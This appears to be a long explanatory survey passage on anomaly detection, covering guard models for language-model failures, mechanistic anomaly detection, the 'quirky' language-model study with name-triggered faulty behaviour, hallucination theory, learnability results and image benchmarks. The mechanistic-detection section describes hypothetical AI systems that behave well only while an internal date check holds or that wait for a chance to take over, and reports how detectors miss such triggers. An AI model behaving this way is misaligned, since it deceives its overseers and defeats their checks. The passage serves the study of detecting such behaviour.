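With its threshold set so that it rarely flagged ordinary safe conversations, the guard model caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding both perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 45%, a larger gain than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters, but the combination still missed more than half. It can also raise false alarms on harmless but unusual text, which is why the benchmark includes safe conversations translated into Swahili. Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data once the detector flags them.

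High perplexity can also be a sign that a classifier will be unreliable. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested probes, small classifiers that use a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. All of them became less accurate as the statements' perplexity rose. The activations may indicate truth well for familiar statements, but a probe trained on those statements can't be relied on for unfamiliar ones.

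### Detecting an unusual mechanism

A text can look ordinary and still make a model behave unusually. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch such cases by looking for unusual processing inside the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) explains the aim with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. Later, the system predicts the same picture because a robber will replace the diamond with a fake.

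The picture is normal, so a detector that checks only the picture would not flag it. ARC plans to explain why the model predicts the diamond in the trusted examples, then check whether that explanation still holds for the new input. This check differs from testing whether the input is unusual, because a model can process an unusual input in the usual way. ARC acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation".

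Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, discussed a further difficulty in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. Suppose an AI system behaves well as long as an internal check finds that fewer than 50 days have passed, and training ends on day 40. The check gives the same result throughout training, so a detector could flag the first different result. But the same rule would flag a harmless system the first time it processed a date in a new year.

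Xu argued that if new inputs come from the same source as a million trusted examples, a detector can flag everything it has never seen before and still raise false alarms only about once in a million inputs. That guarantee no longer holds if conditions change. One could describe the usual reasoning more broadly, so that reporting on an unexpected coup counts as ordinary journalism. Filan objected that a broad enough description would also cover a system that had always been waiting for a chance to take over, and Xu agreed that this was a valid objection.

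Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a simpler, statistical version. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. The detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names, so a detector could not succeed just by remembering the four names it had learned from.

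The detectors used several kinds of internal measurement:

- The activations themselves, scored by the Mahalanobis distance or by the local outlier factor, which checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do.
- Estimates of how much the answer would change if one replaced the output of each attention head, a component that combines information from different tokens.
- The features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations through a small number of active features. One score counted the features that had never been active on trusted inputs.

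Using only trusted data, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. The best averages for any detector limited to trusted data were 0.85 and 0.76. Results varied greatly between tasks. In this table, "mean" is the average AUROC over the detectors, and "best" is the highest AUROC among them.

| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
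|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The "best" columns are optimistic, because nobody could pick the best detector for a task without examples of its anomalies. On hemispheres, inference and science questions, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently in the test, so the detectors had no unusual behaviour to find. Detection was also poor on populations and sentiment, even though Llama had learned to treat the names differently there.

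In the populations and science questions, the correct answer was almost always "true" for the easy ones and "false" for the hard ones. Even normal test inputs therefore differed sharply from the trusted ones, which is the problem of harmless novelty that Xu and Filan discussed.

Combining detectors may not help much, because most detectors based on activations seem to pick up the same differences. Across tasks and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those from counting new autoencoder features. Results from estimates of each attention head's effect were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining these estimates with activation-based detectors did no better than using either kind alone.

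A good score does not prove that a detector found the faulty reasoning. In Mistral, the detector did well on modular addition even though switching the name barely changed the model's behaviour, so it was probably responding to something else about the prompts. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may serve as weak detectors where mistakes do little harm, but are not ready for high-stakes use.

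### Why a good model of text still produces falsehoods

Detection concerns the texts a model receives, but a language model also generates text, and some of it is false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why learning the distribution of true statements generally doesn't prevent a model from producing false ones, even if every training text is true. The argument uses the language model to classify statements as valid or invalid.

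Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. The training texts follow a distribution p in which errors have zero probability. The trained model generates texts from its own distribution p̂, and err is the probability that a generated text is an error.

Now mix training texts and random errors in equal numbers, and call a text valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|. This is the same kind of boundary as the one between normal data and a uniform background. If err_iiv is this classifier's error rate (the initials stand for "is it valid"), then

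err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the share of training texts above the threshold and the share of the model's own texts above it.

The bound follows from the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The mixture is half training texts and half errors, so 2 · err_iiv is the share of errors the classifier accepts plus the share of training texts it rejects.

1. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| under the model. The share of errors accepted is therefore no more than the model's total probability for them.
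2. The share of training texts rejected is at most δ more than the share of the model's own texts below the threshold. Some of those texts are errors. The rest are valid, and there are at most |V| of them with a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so together they contribute at most |V|/|E|.

Adding the two parts gives 2 · err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the bound.

Ordinary training tends to make δ small. If training texts fell above the threshold more often than the model's own texts, slightly raising the probability of every text above it would lower the cross-entropy loss. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match the actual frequencies.

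Suppose a model has to complete a sentence about a stranger's birthday, and its training gives no clue to the date. One date is correct and the other 364 are errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the correct one, so err_iiv is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound therefore implies an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365.

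If the texts to be imitated always state a date, a model that always answers "I don't know" avoids errors by not matching their distribution, and its δ is 1.

For facts with no pattern to learn, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from facts that appear only once in training. Alan Turing had shown that the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, proved a similar result for a setting without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

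The full theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, and small terms for δ and the number of possible answers. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate for birthdays is about 18% with a hundred million examples and 8% with a million. The 20% figure is therefore an estimate for very large training sets.

A model that matched the training distribution p exactly would make no errors, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this would take a prohibitive amount of data. A model that learns the distribution only approximately can learn what a birthday announcement looks like without learning when each person's birthday is. It then gives a false date the same probability as the true one, so likelihood can't be used to detect the error.

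The model's probabilities do show uncertainty, since no date gets more than 0.3%. The false answer sounds confident because generating text means picking one date and stating it. A model could instead learn to answer "I don't know" when its probabilities are this spread out. Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for models trained solely to imitate text.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that most tests of language models discourage them from admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold in the question and penalising wrong answers accordingly. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being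 right is above 90%.

The bound also assumes that prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar prompts as a separate cause of error. For example, a model whose training data often included the riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead may still answer an unusual variant incorrectly.

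## How far can any detector be trusted on anomalies nobody foresaw?

An engineer can limit a detector's false alarms using normal data alone, but can guarantee a limit on missed anomalies only by assuming something about how anomalies differ from normal inputs.

### Every score has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues proved that for practically any anomaly score, some source of anomalies has the same distribution of scores as the normal inputs. A score reduces an input's thousands of values to one number, so many different inputs share each score. One can build an undetectable source by drawing normal inputs and replacing each with a different input that has the same score. The new inputs are distributed differently from the normal ones, but their scores have the same distribution, so any threshold flags the same share of both and the AUROC is 0.5. Knowing p(x) exactly doesn't help, because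 a score computed from it is still a single number.

Sorting the pixel values in an image of the grey static from dark to light turns it into a smooth gradient, but changes neither its distance from plain grey nor its average brightness. A density threshold, a typical-set test and a test of average brightness would therefore all do no better than chance at telling sorted images from unsorted ones, although a person would notice the difference at once. A score that compared neighbouring pixels would catch the sorted images, but it would miss other anomalies.

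Under the theorem, every other source is anomalous, including those that differ only in how often each ordinary pet photograph appears, which few people would want a detector to flag. The theorem also covers only detectors that judge one input at a time, and it doesn't show that the anomalies people meet in practice fall into the blind spots. It still rules out a guarantee for all anomalies, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that anyone analysing a detector must specify which anomalies it is meant to catch.

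### When detection can be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues looked for assumptions that would make a guarantee possible. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Most of the details here come from the longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

They start with a set of possible situations, each consisting of a normal source and an anomaly source. An algorithm trains only on normal inputs. Detection is learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error its detectors could achieve, in every situation and at a rate that doesn't depend on the situation. The algorithm doesn't know α, the share of anomalies among future inputs, so learning requires that

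lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) · lowest error on normal inputs + α · lowest error on anomalies

This holds only if a single detector can do as well as possible on both kinds of input at once.

Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and anomalies between 1 and 3. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on normal inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on anomalies, so the right-hand side is zero. But no detector can classify inputs between 1 and 2 correctly for both sources. If 10% of all inputs are anomalies, the best detector accepts inputs in that range, and if 90% are, it rejects them. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

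Detection may not be learnable even if the two sources never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that, for fully connected networks, it is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition. With a finite number of possible images, even a detector that accepted only the exact images in its training set would eventually succeed, because it would never accept an anomaly and would run out of new normal images to reject. But this helps little in practice, because there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

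*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a weaker definition of learnability that lets the amount of training data needed vary with the situation. The table shows what learning to detect anomalies requires when they never overlap with normal inputs.

| Further assumption | Learnable? | With an amount of data fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
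| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates the two | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| One source's density changes no faster than a known limit | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| The normal region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The normal region is convex and the normal source has a density | Yes | No |

A gap between normal inputs and anomalies is the easiest assumption to picture. If every anomaly is more than a distance τ from every possible normal input, a detector that accepts exactly the inputs within τ of a training example will never accept an anomaly. Its false alarm rate will fall toward zero as training examples fill the normal region.

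But filling the region can take a very large number of examples. Suppose normal inputs occupy a cube with sides of 1 and the gap is 0.1. Covering the cube takes at least 32 examples in two dimensions and about 4 billion in ten. Normal photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, but nobody knows how small. A detector can measure distances between features instead of pixels, but then the gap has to exist in the features. It didn't exist in the network that gave dogs and cats nearly the same features.

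These results apply to far anomalies. Near anomalies may overlap with normal inputs, and Fang and colleagues say that a theory of when near anomalies can be detected is an open question.

### Leaving room for "something else"

Philosophers met a similar problem in Bayesian epistemology, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities. A scientist comparing a few theories should leave some probability for all of them being false. Abner Shimony called this possibility the catch-all hypothesis. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the catch-all C given the evidence x, p(C|x), in the same way as it gave the probability of Smyth's "unknown" state for antennas.

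It is easy to reserve a prior p(C) of 5% for the possibility C that the truth is something nobody has thought of, but hard to specify p(x|C), the probability of the evidence x if C is true.

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier gives "something else" a 5% probability before seeing a photograph, and the photograph shows a wing-like shape that appears in 1 in 1,000 pictures of cats and dogs. If the shape appears in 20% of pictures of other things, the probability of "something else" rises to 91%. If it appears in 1 in 1,000, the probability stays at 5%, and if it appears in 1 in 10,000, the probability falls to 0.5%. The initial 5% is the same in all three cases, so the result depends entirely on the assumption about how often the shape appears in pictures of things outside the classifier's list.

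Smyth made such an assumption when he chose bounds for unknown readings. An ordinary softmax classifier gives the catch-all a prior of zero, so no photograph can raise its probability. Wesley Salmon suggested comparing only the listed theories with one another, because p(x|C) doesn't affect the ratios of their probabilities. That works for choosing between "cat" and "dog", but it can't show that both are wrong.

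Some detectors represent the catch-all as a list of words. NegLabel, which Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, uses a network such as CLIP to compare an image with the names of the known classes and with thousands of other words. Its score is the known names' share of the total similarity. NegLabel picks the words least similar to those names, so it probably works better on far anomalies than on an unlisted breed of dog. Later methods use a language model to suggest likely anomalies, or choose the words in other ways, as *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) does. Zhang and colleagues' theorem still applies to the resulting score, whichever words are chosen.

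### A guarantee about false alarms

Conformal p-values, which come from work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, limit false alarms without any assumption about anomalies. Set aside n normal inputs that played no part in training and compute their anomaly scores, s₁ to s_n. For a new input with score s, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of held-out scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the input if p is at most α, which here stands for the false alarm rate one is willing to accept.

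If the new input is normal, its score and the n held-out scores are n + 1 draws from the same source, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank among them. The chance that it is among the k highest is therefore k/(n + 1). The p-value is at most α only if the score is among the α(n + 1) highest, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α, and ties only make false alarms rarer.

With 999 held-out inputs and a limit of 5%, the detector flags a new input if at most 49 held-out scores are as high or higher. It flags a normal input 50 times in 1,000. The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. Without it, an input with the highest score would get a p-value of zero, although a normal input has the highest score once in 1,000 times.

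The 5% is an average over possible held-out sets. For any one set of 999, the true false alarm rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. The guarantee fails if normal inputs change, for instance when fog makes the dogs harder to see.

The derivation does not involve anomalies, so it gives no information about how many the detector misses. A score drawn at random gives valid p-values but catches only 5% of anomalies. Softmax confidence does even worse in the example of the two bell curves at −2 and 2. It also gives valid p-values, but a detector that uses them accepts practically every anomaly from N(6, 1).

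### When anomalies are rare

In the Mahalanobis++ example with one anomaly in 100 images, most alarms were false. When anomalies are rarer, the share of false alarms grows, even for a better detector. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, and the detector catches 90% of anomalies but also flags 5% of normal inputs.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
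| Normal inputs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All inputs | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or 1.8%, so someone has to check more than 50 alarms, on average, to find each real one. The detector is still useful, because a flagged input is about 18 times as likely to be an anomaly as an input picked at random, and only about 1 in 9,500 accepted inputs is an anomaly.

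For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate to about 0.09% while still catching 90% of anomalies. With n held-out inputs, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so reaching that rate would also take at least about 1,100 held-out inputs. A stricter threshold normally misses more anomalies, and neither AUROC nor FPR@95 shows how many more.

Nobody knows how common unforeseen anomalies are or what share of them a detector will catch. Researchers can use benchmarks to estimate that share only for the anomalies the benchmarks contain.

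### Near and far anomalies on current benchmarks

OpenOOD, the most widely used benchmark, scores near and far anomalies separately. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) uses ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the normal images. It counts NINCO and SSB-Hard, a set of related object classes, as near anomalies, and textures, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, a broad collection, as far ones.

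The newest benchmark, Fi-ImageNet-1k, appeared in September 2026 and contains only images that people once mistook for one of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues used it to test 21 scores on eight networks. The table lists some of their results alongside other ImageNet results. The studies use different networks and differ in details of their normal images, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

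| Anomalies | Network and score | FPR@95 | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures (far) | ResNet-50, largest logit | 54% | Li and colleagues |
| Textures (far) | DINOv2, largest logit | 34% | Li and colleagues |
| ImageNet-OOD (other objects) | ResNet-50, largest logit | 80% | Li and colleagues |
| ImageNet-OOD (other objects) | DINOv2, largest logit | 45% | Li and colleagues |
| NINCO (near) | ConvNeXtV2-L, Mahalanobis++ | 18% | Müller and Hein |
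| NINCO (near) | CLIP with negative texts | 61% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k (near) | ResNet-50, best of 21 scores | 80% | Rozumnyi and colleagues |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k (near) | DINOv3-7B, relative Mahalanobis++ | 64% | Rozumnyi and colleagues |

Li and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, found far anomalies easier to detect, but near anomalies vary widely in difficulty. On EVA02-L, the best score for each benchmark accepted 3.8 times as large a share of Fi-ImageNet-1k as of NINCO. Every combination of network and score in the study accepted at least 51% of Fi-ImageNet-1k, including those using networks that match images with text.

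A detector's result on one pair of datasets may also not hold when the normal images and the anomalies are swapped. The CLIP method with negative texts accepted 37% of CIFAR-100 images as normal when CIFAR-10 was the normal set, but 60% of CIFAR-10 images when the two were swapped.

### Does any family of methods win?

The best method differs from study to study. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared methods from two research fields on nine mostly small datasets. Among scores that need no special training, the largest logit and the energy tended to do best. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, Mahalanobis++ or its relative version did best on six of the eight networks. *ICONIC-444* (2026), using a collection of 3.1 million images, found that scores based on features consistently beat those based on logits. GRAM, which uses features from early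 as well as late layers, did best there, but its error rates on near and far anomalies were still too high for practical use.

How well a score detects anomalies depends on how the network was trained. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 scores on eight sets of anomalies, using 56 versions of ResNet-50 that had the same design and were all trained on ImageNet, but by different methods. No score was best throughout.

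They also tested whether more accurate classifiers detect anomalies better, as is commonly believed. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50, which classifies 76.2% of images correctly (rank correlation 0.38). Most of the networks below that level had trained on deliberately altered images, which lowers accuracy. Above that level, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose, but the correlation was very weak (−0.08). Methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, raise accuracy but compress the features into a smaller range, so normal images and anomalies overlap more. Detection worsened most with scores based on the network's outputs and was steadier with scores based on distances or other feature statistics.

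This is a problem for tables of results compiled from different papers. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), for example, takes the figures for competing methods from those methods' own papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard. Such a table can rank methods on one standard network, but the order may change on a network trained differently.

Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure almost solved small benchmarks but struggled on large ones. They attribute much of its earlier success to training anomalies that resembled the test anomalies, and had trouble choosing training anomalies that would cover everything ImageNet leaves out.

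### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining on more images seems to help more than any choice of score. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, accepted 80.2% of the anomalies with its best score. DINOv3-7B, which had learned its features from about 1.7 billion unlabelled images, accepted 64.4%. Rozumnyi and colleagues trained only a final layer for it on ImageNet. For these two networks, the best score beat the second best by just 2.1 and 2.8 percentage points.

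DINOv3-7B is also a much larger network, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of size. When Krumpl and colleagues kept both the network and the data fixed, higher accuracy didn't reliably improve detection. This suggests that when Li and colleagues saw detection improve with accuracy across 54 networks, much of the improvement came from larger networks and more data.

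Like ImageNet-21K, a pretraining collection of 1.7 billion images probably includes many of the things that benchmarks use as anomalies. These benchmarks therefore test whether a detector can recognise familiar things outside its list of classes. They provide much weaker evidence about how it handles things that were also absent from the pretraining data.

### Anomalies among the normal images

Benchmarks also contain errors that affect the scores. To build Fi-ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues examined 2,597 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. An earlier project could not assign these 2,597 to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators judged each image using reverse image search, a description from a language model and pictures of similar classes. A third joined when they disagreed.

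Annotators found that 655 images show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels an electric ray. Another 962 images do show a known class, and the annotators couldn't decide on the remaining 980.

Other ImageNet benchmarks count all 655 mislabelled images as normal, so when a detector correctly flags the barb, they score it as a false alarm. A threshold that accepts 95% of the validation images rejects the other 2,500. A detector that catches 36% of the mislabelled images, as the DINOv3-7B network did, would flag about 230 of them, so nearly a tenth of the 2,500 supposed false alarms would be correct.

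The anomalies in Fi-ImageNet-1k went through the same collection process as the normal images, so a detector can't succeed by noticing a different style of photograph, as it could on benchmarks that take anomalies from elsewhere. But the test is unusually hard, because every image in it had already misled a person. With 655 images, the sampling error on a rate of 64% is about 2 percentage points, so the small gaps between the best scores may not mean much. Taking the best of 21 scores also makes the figures slightly optimistic.

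### Anomalies that look more normal than normal inputs

Another common test holds out one class of a labelled dataset as the anomaly and treats the others as normal. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, June 2026) showed that the result can depend mainly on which class is held out.

They tested this on three datasets with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette (a subset of ImageNet). They represented each image either by its pixels or by latent codes, the hidden variables of a variational autoencoder trained on the normal images. They used three scorers that need no labels: distance to the nearest neighbours, local outlier factor, and isolation forest, which is based on random cuts.

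To predict when the test would be unreliable, they defined a leakage index. For each image i, find its k nearest neighbours and compute the share that belong to a different class:

ℓ_k(i) = (number of the k neighbours with a different label) / k

The index is the average share of an image's neighbours that belong to other classes. It is 0 if every image has neighbours only from its own class. With ten equally common classes, it would be about 0.9 if the neighbours were random.

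The inversion rate is the share of held-out classes with an AUROC below 0.5, meaning the anomalies tended to score as more normal than the normal images. The next column gives the share with an AUROC within 0.05 of chance. Both rates are averages over the three scorers.

| Dataset | Representation | Leakage index | Inversion rate | Near chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
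| Fashion-MNIST | Latent codes | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent codes | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Imagenette | Latent codes | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Each row covers 30 combinations of ten held-out classes and three scorers. One was inverted for Fashion-MNIST pixels, and 15 were for CIFAR-10 latent codes. Inversions occur when the held-out class lies in a crowded part of the space while some normal images lie far out. If the held-out class is compact and sits among nine varied normal classes, its images can be closer to normal images than many normal images are to each other.

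Reversing the score would fix the inverted classes but invert the others, and a user who doesn't know which anomaly will turn up can't know whether to reverse it. Ascárate and colleagues argue that a stronger detector wouldn't solve this either, because a good AUROC on one held-out class may only reflect quirks of that class.

The evidence for that last claim is weaker than the evidence for the inversions themselves. All the scorers were simple, and neither pixels nor these latent codes separate the classes of CIFAR-10 well. Features from a large pretrained network would probably have much lower leakage and fewer inversions. The two Fashion-MNIST rows also have almost the same leakage but inversion rates of 0.03 and 0.23, so the index doesn't always predict the inversion rate. Still, the index is easy to compute for any set of features, and a high value is a good reason to report the result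 for each held-out class as well as the average.
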